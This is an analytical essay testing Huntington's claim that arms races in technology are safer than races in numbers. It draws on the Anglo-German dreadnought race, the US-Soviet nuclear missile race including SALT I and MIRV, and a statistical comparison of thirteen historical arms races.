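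Critics think Fisher took an unnecessary risk. Brooks's *Dreadnought* (2007) stresses the technical risks of relying on turbines and big guns alone. According to Ross, Brooks accepts that such ships may have been inevitable, but thinks Britain could safely have delayed the race by building another set of improved older battleships. A review of a recent book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Dreadnoughts and Super-Dreadnoughts* (2022), also calls the decision a gamble, because Germany and the United States were already making more steel than Britain in 1895. But Britain still had far more shipyards and marine engineering works, which mattered more than steel.

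The results mostly support Fisher. When Germany's first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, Britain already had five, plus three battlecruisers, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. Germany never caught up in dreadnoughts, as France briefly had in ironclads. Waiting might also have worked, since Britain had recovered after France caught up. Going first makes sense for a leader if a rival is close to the same invention and the leader can build faster. If no rival is close, the leader would do better to wait and keep its old advantage for longer.

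### Whether Fisher was thinking of Germany

In the traditional account by the historian Arthur Marder, Fisher saw Germany as the main threat and built dreadnoughts to contain it. Several later historians, whose work Ross reviews, disagree. Jon Sumida argued in 1989 that Fisher's main problem was that Britain could no longer afford all the types of warship it needed. Charles Fairbanks argued in 1991 that Fisher wanted to save money by standardising guns and ammunition, and to protect British trade from fast French cruisers.

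On this view, Fisher preferred the battlecruiser, which had a battleship's guns, more speed and thinner armour. Nicholas Lambert (not the Lambert who wrote on the ironclads) adds that Fisher planned to leave the defence of home waters to submarines and torpedo craft, so that battlecruisers could protect the empire. The 1905-06 shipbuilding programme is some evidence for this. It included only one battleship, the *Dreadnought*, and four battlecruisers, of which the navy built three.

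Ross thinks Fisher used the *Dreadnought* to demonstrate the new technology as a step towards the battlecruiser. But in January 1906 Fisher's own committee recommended that all the large ships in the next programme should be battleships. Japan had just defeated Russia, which left Germany as the only likely opponent, and Germany was building battleships. Fisher had also hurried the *Dreadnought* through Portsmouth dockyard in little more than a year, so it was ready about two years before the first battlecruiser. This made it harder for him to argue that battleships were out of date.

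Seligmann rejects much of the newer interpretation. In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* (2015), he objects that its supporters dismiss inconvenient documents as smokescreens and claim that the navy destroyed those that would have proved them right. Only about 2 percent of the Admiralty's registered files survive, but its indexes list the rest, so historians can check whether a missing file ever existed. Fisher also created a new Home Fleet of the latest battleships and stationed it at the Nore, facing the North Sea, which he would hardly have done if he had wanted to leave home waters to submarines.

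The dispute affects how far the *Dreadnought* was part of the race, because Huntington counts arming as part of a race only if it responds to a rival. Saving money was clearly one of Fisher's reasons for building the ship. According to the history blog Navy General Board, he saw cost effectiveness as its main advantage in a policy summary of January 1907. The first *Dreadnought* may therefore have been only partly a response to Germany. The battleships that followed were much more clearly a response to Germany, whatever kind of fleet Fisher would have preferred.

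### The 1909 scare and the count of ships

Germany amended its navy law in 1906 and 1908, adding six large cruisers and four battleships. Hansard's *HC Deb 13 March 1911 vol 22 cc1857-8* (1911) records the British estimate that these changes would raise Germany's average naval spending for 1908 to 1917 from £11.3 million to £20.4 million a year. The British government, which wanted money for social reform, approved only two large ships for 1908-09.

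In early 1909 the British began to suspect that Germany was building faster than it had announced. *British and German Ship-Building* (1909), in the New Zealand newspaper The Colonist, described the new activity in German yards as "sudden and not satisfactorily explained". The British government authorised four "contingency" dreadnoughts besides the four already planned for that year. The fears later proved groundless, but Britain built all eight ships.

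Spending is in millions of pounds for British financial years (April to March). Figures for new ships include their guns and come from the answer to Parliament of 22 March 1911, so the last row is an estimate. Total British spending for 1903-04 and 1908-09 is from Huntington and for 1904-05 from Seligmann. The other figures are from Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*.

| Year | British navy, total | British new ships | German new ships |
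|---|---|---|---|
| 1903-04 | 35.5 | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| 1904-05 | 36.8 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| 1908-09 | 32.2 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 1909-10 | 35.7 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 1910-11 | 40.4 | 14.7 | 11.4 |
| 1911-12 | 44.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |

British spending on new ships doubled in three years, while German spending grew by half and then levelled off. In 1911 Germany's strength in dreadnoughts and battlecruisers reached 64 percent of Britain's, the highest figure Huntington found in the eight years after 1905. By then Britain aimed to have a fleet at least 60 percent larger than Germany's, so even at its peak Germany only slightly exceeded the 62.5 percent that Britain was prepared to accept.

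Designs also kept improving while both sides counted ships. British battleships moved from 12-inch to 13.5-inch and then 15-inch guns, and the *Queen Elizabeth*, from the 1912 programme, was almost 80 percent heavier than the *Dreadnought*. Huntington wrote that if Germany had introduced a "super-Dreadnought" in 1909, Britain would have had to start the race over. Instead, Britain introduced the improvements itself, and each one raised the cost to Germany of keeping up.

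In June 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, compared Britain's and Germany's most recent shipbuilding programmes. The British ships could fire 215,000 pounds of shell at once and the German ones 55,120 pounds, a wider gap than a count of ships would show. Admiral Sir John Jellicoe thought Churchill was overconfident. He compared ships of the same age by weight and warned that it was dangerous to assume that British ships were superior or even equal.

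Each side wanted to limit the kind of competition that suited the other. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, Britain proposed a freeze on warship building, which would have preserved its lead. The following year Tirpitz asked privately whether Britain would limit the size of ships and guns. Fisher replied, "Tell him I'll see him d—d first". Huntington's advice to cap numbers and leave innovation free would therefore have favoured Britain, and Germany had little reason to accept it.

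### Did naval spending fall?

Huntington used British naval spending to argue that a new type of weapon need not make a race more expensive. He wrote that spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903-04 to £32.2 million in 1908-09, which he described as the five years after the introduction of the *Dreadnought*. His figures are sound, but the comparison is misleading because the first year ended before Fisher took office and the last came when spending was near a temporary low. Spending passed its 1903-04 level in 1909-10. By 1913-14 it was £48.7 million according to Seligmann and £52.8 million according to the Churchill Archives Centre, a rise of at least 37 percent in ten years.

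Part of the early fall does fit Huntington's argument. Fisher scrapped large numbers of old ships, which saved running costs and freed their crews for new ones. The British navy needed only 510 more men in 1910-11 than in 1904-05, while Germany's added 19,245. But Britain also saved money by ordering fewer large ships. It could do this because it was on better terms with France and because Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet, neither of which had anything to do with the *Dreadnought*.

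Another official comparison is more favourable to Huntington. In the early 1900s the navy paid for some of its building works with loans, which the annual budget left out. Hansard puts naval spending, with those loans included and interest payments removed, at £39.6 million for 1904-05 and £39.3 million for 1910-11. On this basis Britain spent no more after the 1909 scare than it had before the *Dreadnought*, and the large increase began only in 1911.

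Better ships were one cause of that increase. The *Queen Elizabeth* cost £3.0 million, 69 percent more than the *Dreadnought*, and a 13.5-inch shell cost twice as much as a 12-inch one. The navy was also buying aircraft, radio equipment and oil. Germany had no early saving to offset such costs. The price of a German battleship rose from 24 million to 45 million marks, and the naval budget more than doubled between 1905 and 1914. Huntington's claim holds for the first few years after an invention, but not for a long race in which each side keeps building larger and better versions.

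### Why Germany gave up, and what followed

Germany could not afford to compete in numbers, size and quality at once. Britain's 1909 budget had introduced new taxes, but the German government had no comparable source of money. After the Moroccan crisis of 1911, it gave priority to the army, and Germany went from starting four large warships a year to starting two. A 1912 amendment to the navy law still provided for 15,000 more men to keep more ships ready for war all year round, but the navy struggled to recruit enough specialists. Even Tirpitz came to accept the British ratio of 16 to 10.

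Huntington treats the outcome as a British victory in numbers, while the editors of the 1987 reprint class the race as first quantitative, then qualitative. The two kinds of competition were hard to separate. The *Dreadnought* reduced the value of the old fleets, but how many of the new ships each side had depended on its money and shipyards. Innovation did not keep the rivals equal here, because Britain was both the richer side and the innovator.

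The race ended without a war between the two navies. Britain could restore its lead by building more ships, so it had little reason to attack the German fleet during what Tirpitz called the danger zone, when the fleet was still too weak to defend itself. Germany lost the race gradually, and losing did not make it less secure, because its safety depended mainly on its army.

Losing the naval race made the German navy more willing to fight. Tirpitz needed about two decades of peace to complete his fleet, and Seligmann shows that Tirpitz opposed any policy that might cause a war before then. Once the plan failed, he no longer had this reason for restraint. In October 1913 he said that a great nation would gain more honour by fighting for its chief aim, even at the risk of ruin, than by tamely giving up its future.

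In December 1912 Tirpitz wanted to avoid war until the summer of 1914, when dreadnoughts could use the widened Kiel Canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. New British ships were due soon afterwards, and Jellicoe expected Britain's advantage to be smallest around the end of 1914. This is consistent with Huntington's peak of 1911, because his count stops in 1913.

Fear of the growing Russian army influenced Germany's decisions in July 1914 more than these naval calculations did. The naval race mainly affected which powers Britain sided with. France and Russia had been Britain's chief rivals at sea when Tirpitz made his plan, but in August 1914 Britain joined them in the war against Germany.

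## American and Soviet nuclear missiles, 1945 to 1991

In 1958 Huntington argued that arms races in technology are less likely to end in war than races in numbers, and he hoped above all to keep the race between the United States and the Soviet Union peaceful. For the next three decades the two countries kept replacing their nuclear weapons with better ones, and they never went to war with each other. This seems to support his argument in the most important case, but the new technology also made it easier to destroy a rival's missiles on the ground, and fear of nuclear war might have kept the peace whether the countries competed in numbers or in technology.

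### Six generations of weapons

The first atomic bombs worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Hydrogen bombs, which also fuse light atoms, could be almost a thousand times as powerful. Both countries at first relied on aircraft to carry their bombs. From the late 1950s they added intercontinental missiles, which flew about 25 times as fast. Crews had to load liquid fuel into the earliest missiles shortly before launch, but missiles with solid fuel could stand ready for years in submarines or in silos, which are hardened underground launch tubes. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads and could send them to different targets, a technology called MIRV.

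The table shows how long the United States held each weapon before the Soviet Union matched it.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | 1952 | 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental jet bomber, in service | 1955 | about 1956 | about 1 year |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range test | 1958 | 1957 | none (Soviet lead of about 1 year) |
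| Solid-fuelled intercontinental missile, in service | 1962 | about 1969 | 6 to 7 years |
| MIRV, in service | 1970 | about 1975 | 4 to 5 years |

The dates do not show differences in quality. The Soviet hydrogen device of 1953 was much weaker than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until 1955. The American lead in bombers was longer than the table suggests, because by 1950 the United States had a propeller bomber that could cross an ocean. The American lead in solid fuel mattered less than the dates suggest, because by the late 1960s the Soviet Union had many missiles whose liquid fuel could stay in the tanks.

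Missile accuracy improved too gradually to have a starting date. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought it reasonable to assume that by 1976 or 1977 Soviet missiles would be as accurate as those the United States was introducing in 1969, when he was writing. That would put the American lead at about seven years.

The Soviet Union was therefore rarely far behind in technology, as Huntington expected, but for twenty years it did not reach parity because the United States built more weapons. Timothy Hoyt, in a chapter of the book edited by Mahnken and colleagues, writes that the American stockpile grew from fifty warheads in 1948 to thousands in the mid-1950s. Missiles then made much of the large American bomber fleet less useful, which gave the Soviet Union a new chance to catch up, and it did so by building in large numbers. It added 380 missile silos in the year to autumn 1967,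 just as the United States stopped adding missiles. By 1970, according to Jennings, it had more long-range bombers and missiles in total than the United States.

### Jennings's test

Jennings applied his two thresholds to military spending, soldiers and nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1973. His threshold for a race in numbers was growth of 5 percent a year over three years, and his threshold for a race in technology was new weapons about every five years. He counted only half of the extra American costs of the wars in Korea and Vietnam, because he reasoned that the Soviet Union would see some of those forces as a threat to itself.

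For the armed forces as a whole, he found an intense race in numbers from 1949 to 1953 and possibly a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. He found none from 1945 to 1948 or from 1955 to 1960. After 1968 growth was largely one-sided, because Soviet spending kept rising while the United States made cuts.

Between 1950 and 1960, the explosive power of the American nuclear arsenal rose from about 10 megatons to about 30,000, where one megaton equals a million tons of TNT. After 1963, the number of American bombers and missiles no longer grew fast enough to count as an arms race, but the Soviet number kept rising until 1973. By then the United States was adding warheads instead of missiles.

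Jennings counted six revolutionary changes in offensive nuclear weapons in 28 years, or one every 4.7 years. They were fission bombs, hydrogen bombs, jet bombers, the first long-range missiles, missiles that could be kept fueled and ready, and MIRV. That rate only narrowly passes his five-year test. Fission bombs replaced no earlier nuclear weapon, so there were only five replacements, or one every 5.6 years. The United States also kept its B-52 bombers throughout, so not every change made the previous weapon obsolete. Even so, the pace was much faster than before the Second World War.

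Research spending supports the same conclusion. Research took a steadily growing share of the Soviet military budget, while its share of the American budget levelled off after rising rapidly between 1956 and 1960. Jennings concluded that the race had always involved both numbers and technology, but that technology increasingly predominated. He also noticed that the Soviet Union sometimes used numbers to make up for poorer quality, which he thought might be a normal feature of arms races.

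By the early 1970s, the United States had accepted rough nuclear parity, the two sides had implicitly accepted the borders of central Europe, and Americans were less afraid of war. Jennings took this as support for Huntington, with two reservations. The Soviet Union had quarrelled with China and needed large forces on the Chinese border, which gave it a reason to avoid trouble with the United States. Each superpower could also destroy the other, which made both more cautious. Jennings could not use the figures to separate these explanations from the effect of the kind of arms race.

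The timing of crises gives Huntington some further support. The Korean War broke out during the first race in numbers, and the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 came at the start of the second. But governments also arm because of crises, and the years from 1963 to 1968 were calmer even though the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly.

Jennings's evidence stops at a favourable moment, before relations worsened again in the second half of the 1970s. The race was by then largely about better missiles, but *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t* (Podvig, 2008) describes it as reaching "a particularly dangerous level". Soviet modernisation made Americans feel vulnerable, and the United States began a massive build-up, largely in response. Evidently, an arms race could become more hostile even as it became more technological.

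### Falling American budgets

Wohlstetter doubted that the United States was racing at all. In two 1974 articles, he attacked the common view that American governments exaggerated the Soviet threat, spent more to meet it and so drove the Soviet Union to spend more.

His figures for spending on American strategic forces, extended to 1976 and adjusted for inflation, show a long decline. These forces include long-range bombers and missiles and the defences against them. In 1976 prices, they cost $32.6 billion in 1952, between $24 billion and $28 billion a year in the seven years from 1956, and $7.7 billion in 1976. The 1952 figure dates from the Korean War, but spending still fell by about two-thirds from the late 1950s. The decline is smaller if the totals include a share of general costs such as intelligence and communications. One such calculation puts the 1962 budget at nearly twice that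 of 1976.

The savings came mostly from retired American weapons. In 1956 the US air force had nearly 1,500 B-47 bombers and reconnaissance versions of them, all of which it later scrapped. The number of American air-defence aircraft and missiles fell from more than 8,000 in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972. This is better evidence than the British naval budgets for Huntington's claim that a race in technology moves money from old weapons to new ones, because the decline lasted well over a decade.

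The Soviet Union was less willing than the United States to give up old forces. In 1973 it still had about 2,800 interceptor aircraft, compared with about 560 American ones, and by 1971 it had about 10,000 air-defence missiles. Its military spending rose, as Huntington had warned would happen when governments keep both old and new forces. Jennings gave American planners the same warning.

Wohlstetter also compared 51 forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles, from the American defence secretaries' annual reports to Congress between early 1962 and early 1972, with what the Soviet Union actually deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, so if anything, the forecasts after 1961 tended to be too low. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans expected far more Soviet intercontinental missiles than appeared, was therefore not typical.

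These findings raise the question of whether the two countries were responding to each other, as Huntington's definition of an arms race requires. A secret official history that Mahnken quotes concluded that a conflict between "dread of communism" and "dread of deficit spending" shaped American forces more than direct interaction with the Soviet Union did. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, complained to Congress in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) uses this remark and Wohlstetter's work to argue that American restraint does not lead other countries to show restraint. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, was defending a new round of American nuclear modernisation. His institute, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), later found cases in which American action led to Soviet inaction,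 and the reverse.

In Gray's more convincing account, each side responded to the other, but slowly and loosely. Soviet planners worked in five-year cycles and paid more attention to the overall American effort than to particular weapons. A large rise in American spending would eventually affect Soviet spending, but a new American missile did not automatically lead to a Soviet response. This is still a race under Huntington's definition, though it differs greatly from Richardson's model, in which the two sides react automatically.

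### What SALT I capped

The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, signed in 1972 and known as SALT I, came close to Huntington's advice to cap numbers and leave invention free. One of them froze the number of launchers, meaning silos for intercontinental missiles and launch tubes on submarines, for five years. The United States could have 1,054 silos and up to 710 tubes, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 silos and up to 950 tubes. The agreement barred replacing small missiles with very large ones but otherwise let each side improve its missiles, including their accuracy and the number of warheads they carried. It did not limit bombers. A separate treaty, which had no time limit, restricted defences against missiles.

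Launchers were easy to verify because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but the photographs didn't show how many warheads were inside a missile. Jennings thought limits on quality would generally fail because they were hard to verify and because a treaty cannot list weapons that nobody has imagined yet.

The number of warheads grew rapidly under the cap. An American submarine had 16 launch tubes. With the older Polaris missile it could attack 16 targets, because the three warheads on each missile all fell around the same target. The new Poseidon missile carried ten separately aimed warheads, according to Jennings, which raised the number of targets to 160. In 1970 two American scientists estimated that the United States would have 10,264 separately aimed warheads and the Soviet Union 6,295 once both had finished their MIRV programmes.

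The shift from numbers to technology, which Huntington had predicted, began before SALT I. The United States stopped adding missiles in 1967 and began to deploy MIRV two years before the agreement. Gray thought that the agreements only recorded a balance that already existed. The cap may have had more effect on the Soviet Union, which stopped adding land-based missiles in 1972 and then made the same shift by replacing many of them with MIRVed ones.

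It is less clear whether the world was safer. In 1972 Herbert Scoville, a former senior American official, expected the Russians to have "little excuse" to build more missile sites. Trachtenberg replies that the Soviet warhead stockpile grew dramatically after the treaty on missile defence and that Soviet missiles came to threaten American silos. But the treaty may not have caused that growth. On Gray's account, Soviet programmes had a momentum of their own.

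A more basic problem was that SALT I capped launchers but not warheads. MIRV was a new technology that also increased the number of warheads. Jennings called it more a change in quality than in numbers, since it made most single-warhead missiles obsolescent, but still thought the increase in numbers was destabilising. Each side had more and more warheads to aim at a fixed number of silos. A cap on numbers can therefore make a race more dangerous if it limits the targets but not the weapons that can hit them.

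The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had avoided this problem by limiting quality as well as numbers. It set the total battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3, and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. In the 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay, the editors credit the treaty with ending the naval race between Japan and the United States, and credit it and the London treaty of 1930 with ending the one between Britain and the United States. The rivals turned to cruisers, but they could not get around the battleship limits by building a few enormous ships. The treaty depended on all three governments accepting the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave because it would no longer accept the smaller share.

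Later nuclear treaties also limited more than launchers. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, which banned a whole class of weapon regardless of quality. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, limited warheads as well as launchers. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that a treaty can be a way to compete, and that START I tipped the nuclear balance in America's favour because it embodied the American idea of a stable balance rather than a compromise between the two sides' views.

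### How better missiles could reward a first strike

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Whether it can succeed against silos depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a distance R, and half of all warheads land within a distance c of their target. On the usual assumptions about how shots scatter, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

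p = 1 − 0.5^((R/c)²)

If R and c are equal, p is 50 percent. Reducing the typical miss by a third raises p to about 80 percent. Achieving the same result without better accuracy would require a warhead more than three times as powerful, because R grows only with the cube root of explosive power. Better accuracy therefore allowed the United States to use smaller bombs. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* estimates that the total explosive power of the American stockpile fell 75 percent between 1960 and 1983, and attributes the fall more to military reasons such as accuracy than to arms control.

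MIRV lets an attacker target every silo of an equally large missile force without using all its own missiles. If two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and each missile has one warhead, an attacker that aims one at every enemy silo uses its whole force. If each missile has three warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo with 667 missiles and keep the other 333.

| Warheads per missile | Chance that each destroys its target | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left |
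|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 50% | 333 | 250 |
| 3 | 80% | 333 | 40 |

With single warheads, the attacker uses up all its missiles and leaves the defender with 200. With MIRV but without high accuracy, the two sides end up nearly level. With both, the attacker ends up more than eight times as strong as the defender. The defender could protect itself by digging another 1,000 silos, because the same attack would then take 4,000 warheads and the attacker has only 3,000. A cap on silos, like the one in SALT I, rules this out.

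In a crisis, both governments can do this calculation. Each would rather avoid war, but if war seems unavoidable, each would much rather be the side with 333 missiles than the side with 40. Each also knows that the other is thinking the same, so a government may attack because it fears that its rival is about to attack out of fear. The advantage of striking first might last only hours, whereas in a preventive war the balance shifts over years.

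An improvement in quality can therefore reward the side that shoots first, even when the two sides are exactly equal. This is an objection to Huntington, who relied on parity and on the slow production of new weapons. Parity does not protect either side's silos, and slow production does not help when both sides already have the weapons.

According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, no state can hope to gain from nuclear war once both sides have large arsenals that can survive an attack, so further competition should be pointless. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, calls this the dominant theory of nuclear politics but disputes it. According to a review in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Green asks why the superpowers, especially the United States, kept competing between 1969 and 1979. Milne (2017) argues that such rivals can either accept that each will stay vulnerable to the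 other or seek weapons that promise to make nuclear war more tolerable. The superpowers' continued competition suggests that they chose to seek such weapons.

Leaders' behaviour is imperfect evidence of what they believed. In the *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book, the political scientist Scott Sagan gives more weight to organisations and bureaucracies. An air force may want a more accurate missile because it always wants better missiles, even if it has no plan to strike first. A rival that sees only the missile cannot easily tell whether there is such a plan. Former Soviet officials recalled that American missile deployments had convinced their high command that the missiles were first-strike weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

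### What a first strike would have left

Silos held only part of each arsenal, which is the main reply to this objection. A single American submarine with Poseidon missiles carried 160 warheads. To disarm the United States, the Soviet Union would have had to find and sink every such submarine at sea, destroy the bombers before they took off and hit the silos, all at about the same time. Even the 40 missiles left in the example's last row carry 120 warheads, enough to destroy most of a country's large cities.

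Under Powell's condition for preventive war, an attack is not worthwhile if war would destroy half of what is at stake, however much the odds shift. A first strike on silos alone would not have brought the damage below that level. The Soviet leadership had evidence of this by 1968, when a Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

Podvig also concludes that Soviet missiles never created the "window of vulnerability" that Americans feared in the late 1970s. If so, even the threat to American silos was smaller than had been calculated. The fear still helped to produce the American build-up that followed.

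Technology had also made retaliatory forces more secure. In the mid-1950s the United States kept as many as 130 aircraft on one base, where a single bomb could have destroyed them. Over the next fifteen years it moved much of its force into silos and submarines. Better communications and safety devices also gave leaders firmer control. If a treaty had frozen technology in 1955, both sides would have kept the forces that were easiest to destroy in a surprise attack. The risk therefore depends on the particular invention. Submarine missiles made striking first less attractive, while accurate land-based MIRVs made it more attractive.

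But the Soviet Union was less secure than the United States. Its early missile submarines were noisy, and it kept most of them in port. Austin Long and Brendan Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence became good at tracking Soviet submarines and, later, missiles on mobile launchers. A retaliatory force that looks safe may be much more vulnerable if the rival secretly knows where it is.

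The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press extend the argument beyond the Cold War. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarises one of their articles, gives two reasons why nuclear weapons are becoming more vulnerable: greater accuracy, which threatens weapons in fixed places, and better remote sensing, which helps to find mobile ones. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, Lieber and Press add that the technology behind accurate missiles is widely available, so Russia, China, Pakistan and others could acquire it.

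For the period up to 1991, the reply is stronger than the objection in the case of a deliberate attack. Neither government could have been confident of destroying enough of the other's weapons, and a mistake would have been disastrous. The objection is stronger in a crisis or a false alarm, because a government that thinks its silos are vulnerable has a reason to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before it knows whether the warning is real. Both countries received false warnings. In November 1979 a training programme made American computers show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites falsely detected American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

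### Why the peace proves little

Hoyt thinks the destructiveness of nuclear weapons gave both sides a powerful reason not to fight. If so, a race in numbers of nuclear weapons might have ended just as peacefully. The superpowers' history cannot settle this, because they had nuclear weapons and a race in technology at the same time.

It is also difficult to prove that deterrence worked. Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, point out that when a nuclear power stops short of a confrontation with another, fear of retaliation may not be the reason, since it may never have meant to go further. The Soviet Union also had China to worry about, as Jennings stressed, and neither superpower wanted territory from the other's homeland.

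Luck may also explain why the arms race did not end in war. The Soviet Union had few of the new missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Partly to catch up quickly, it secretly placed medium-range missiles in Cuba, which led to the Cuban missile crisis. Huntington expected the chance to catch up to calm the weaker side, but here the attempt brought the two countries close to war.

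The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was low. The Soviet Union had the bomb for 42 years, from 1949 to 1991. If the risk of nuclear war was 0.5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one throughout that period was 81 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would have been 43 percent. Peace was therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so someone who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely should still give the higher one about a one in three chance.

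## Sorting past arms races by type and testing the claim

The race between the United States and the Soviet Union cannot show whether competition in technology is safer, because nuclear weapons may have kept the peace by themselves. Comparing many races in numbers with many races in technology would be a better test. Huntington listed thirteen races but did not label each one by type. The editors of the 1987 reprint added these labels and how each race ended, crediting the judgements to Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others.

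### The thirteen races

| Rivals | Forces | Dates | Type | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | Navies | 1840-1866 | Numbers, later technology | Petered out |
| France and Germany | Armies | 1874-1894 | Numbers | Petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia | Navies | 1884-1904 | Numbers | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile | Navies | 1890-1902 | Both | Arms agreement |
| Britain and Germany | Navies | 1898-1912 | Numbers, then technology | Petered out |
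| France and Germany | Armies | 1911-1914 | Numbers | First World War |
| Britain and United States | Navies | 1916-1930 | Both until 1921, then numbers | Arms agreements |
| Japan and United States | Navies | 1916-1922 | Both | Arms agreement |
| France and Germany | Armies | 1934-1939 | Numbers | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and Germany | Armies | 1934-1941 | Numbers | Second World War |
| Germany and Britain | Air forces | 1934-1939 | Both | Second World War |
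| United States and Japan | Navies | 1934-1941 | Numbers | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and United States | Nuclear weapons | 1946-1991 | Mainly technology | No war |

The nuclear race was still going on in 1987, so the editors left its outcome open. They write that five races petered out after about 20 years on average, but their table shows only four. Those four averaged exactly 20 years, so "five" is probably a slip.

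Six of the races were purely in numbers, and four of these ended in war. Of the seven that involved some competition in technology, only the air race between Germany and Britain, in which monoplanes replaced biplanes, ended in war.

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4 | 2 |
| Some technology | 1 | 6 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the type of race made no difference. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of the thirteen races end in war. In 105 of them, exactly four of the five are races in numbers, and in 6, all five are, so the probability is 111/1,287, or 0.086. A two-sided test also counts the 21 ways in which none of the wars follows a race in numbers, which raises the probability to 0.103. Without the nuclear race, the figures are 0.12 and 0.24. Social scientists usually want a probability below 0.05 before they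 treat a pattern as more than chance.

### Two world wars, counted five times

Five of the thirteen races in the table ended in war, one in the First World War and four in the Second. Germany took part in three of those four. Fisher's test assumes that the thirteen outcomes are independent, but Germany's decisions to go to war ended those three races within two years. If the Second World War counts as one case, only two wars are left to compare.

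The labels are also open to question. The people who chose them presumably knew Huntington's thesis and how nearly every race had ended. They classed the first race between the French and German armies as purely in numbers, although both armies adopted magazine rifles and smokeless powder during it. They classed the land races of the 1930s the same way, but Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, treat the tanks and fighter aircraft of the Second World War as new generations. The naval race between the United States and Japan took place while aircraft carriers were becoming important.

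Huntington's list also leaves out the race between France and Prussia from 1866 to 1870. That race involved much new technology and ended in a war unrelated to either world war.

The table shows how the result changes with these choices. Each row gives the result after one change to the original list, and the last column gives the one-sided probability from Fisher's test.

| Version of the list | Numbers only, ended in war | Some technology, ended in war | Probability |
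|---|---|---|---|
| As the editors have it | 4 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 0.09 |
| France and Germany 1874-1894 moved to technology | 4 of 5 | 1 of 8 | 0.03 |
| United States and Japan 1934-1941 moved to technology | 3 of 5 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| All races of 1934-1941 counted as technology | 1 of 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.80 |
| France and Prussia added as technology | 4 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 0.16 |
| Second World War counted once, as numbers | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.13 |
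| Second World War counted once, as technology | 1 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 0.53 |

Reclassifying a single race can make the pattern look convincing or make it nearly disappear. If all the races of the 1930s count as partly technological, races in technology look slightly more dangerous than races in numbers.

Another bias arises because war cuts a race short, leaving less time for a new weapon to appear. The five races that ended in war lasted 5.4 years on average, and the other eight lasted almost 20. Suppose a new generation of weapons arrives every ten years and has no effect on the risk of war. A five-year race then has an even chance of including a new generation, while a race of ten years or more is certain to. Races that end in war will therefore tend to look like races in numbers because they were short.

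Counting years instead of races removes part of this bias. The purely numerical races lasted 62 years in total and four of them ended in war, a rate of 6.5 per hundred years. The others lasted 122 years and one ended in war, a rate of 0.8. But those 122 years include some periods without a major new weapon: the ten years before France launched the *Napoléon*, the eight years of the Anglo-German race before the *Dreadnought*, and the British-American race after 1922. If these 26 years count as racing in numbers, the rates become 4.5 and 1.0. This still supports Huntington's claim, but four of the five races that ended in war ended in the same one, the Second World War.

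### Why spending figures cannot settle it

Since the late 1970s, political scientists have tested statistically whether arms races lead to war. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) found that disputes were more likely to escalate to war when the two states had been arming, whichever of the main measures was used. Those measures come from Horn and Paul Diehl, who were responding to earlier work by Michael Wallace. The measures all identify a race mainly by how fast military spending grows, and some later research also uses the number of soldiers. Because they were designed to test whether arms races are dangerous, the measures do not separate races in numbers from races in technology.

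Suppose a researcher counts a race only when both sides' spending grows by at least 8 percent a year for three years. British naval spending fell in the years around the *Dreadnought*'s launch, then grew by 10 to 13 percent a year from 1908-09 to 1911-12. A researcher who applied the rule to naval budgets would find no race in the years when the technology changed most, and would find one only when Britain began to build the new ships in large numbers. Researchers normally use the total military budget, which would make the naval race even harder to detect because it includes army spending.

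Such a rule would also miss much of the nuclear race, because American spending on strategic forces fell over a long period. It would count a race in technology with flat budgets as a period without a race. If that race ended peacefully, it would strengthen the case that peace goes with the absence of arms races, whereas Huntington would have concluded that a race in technology can be peaceful.

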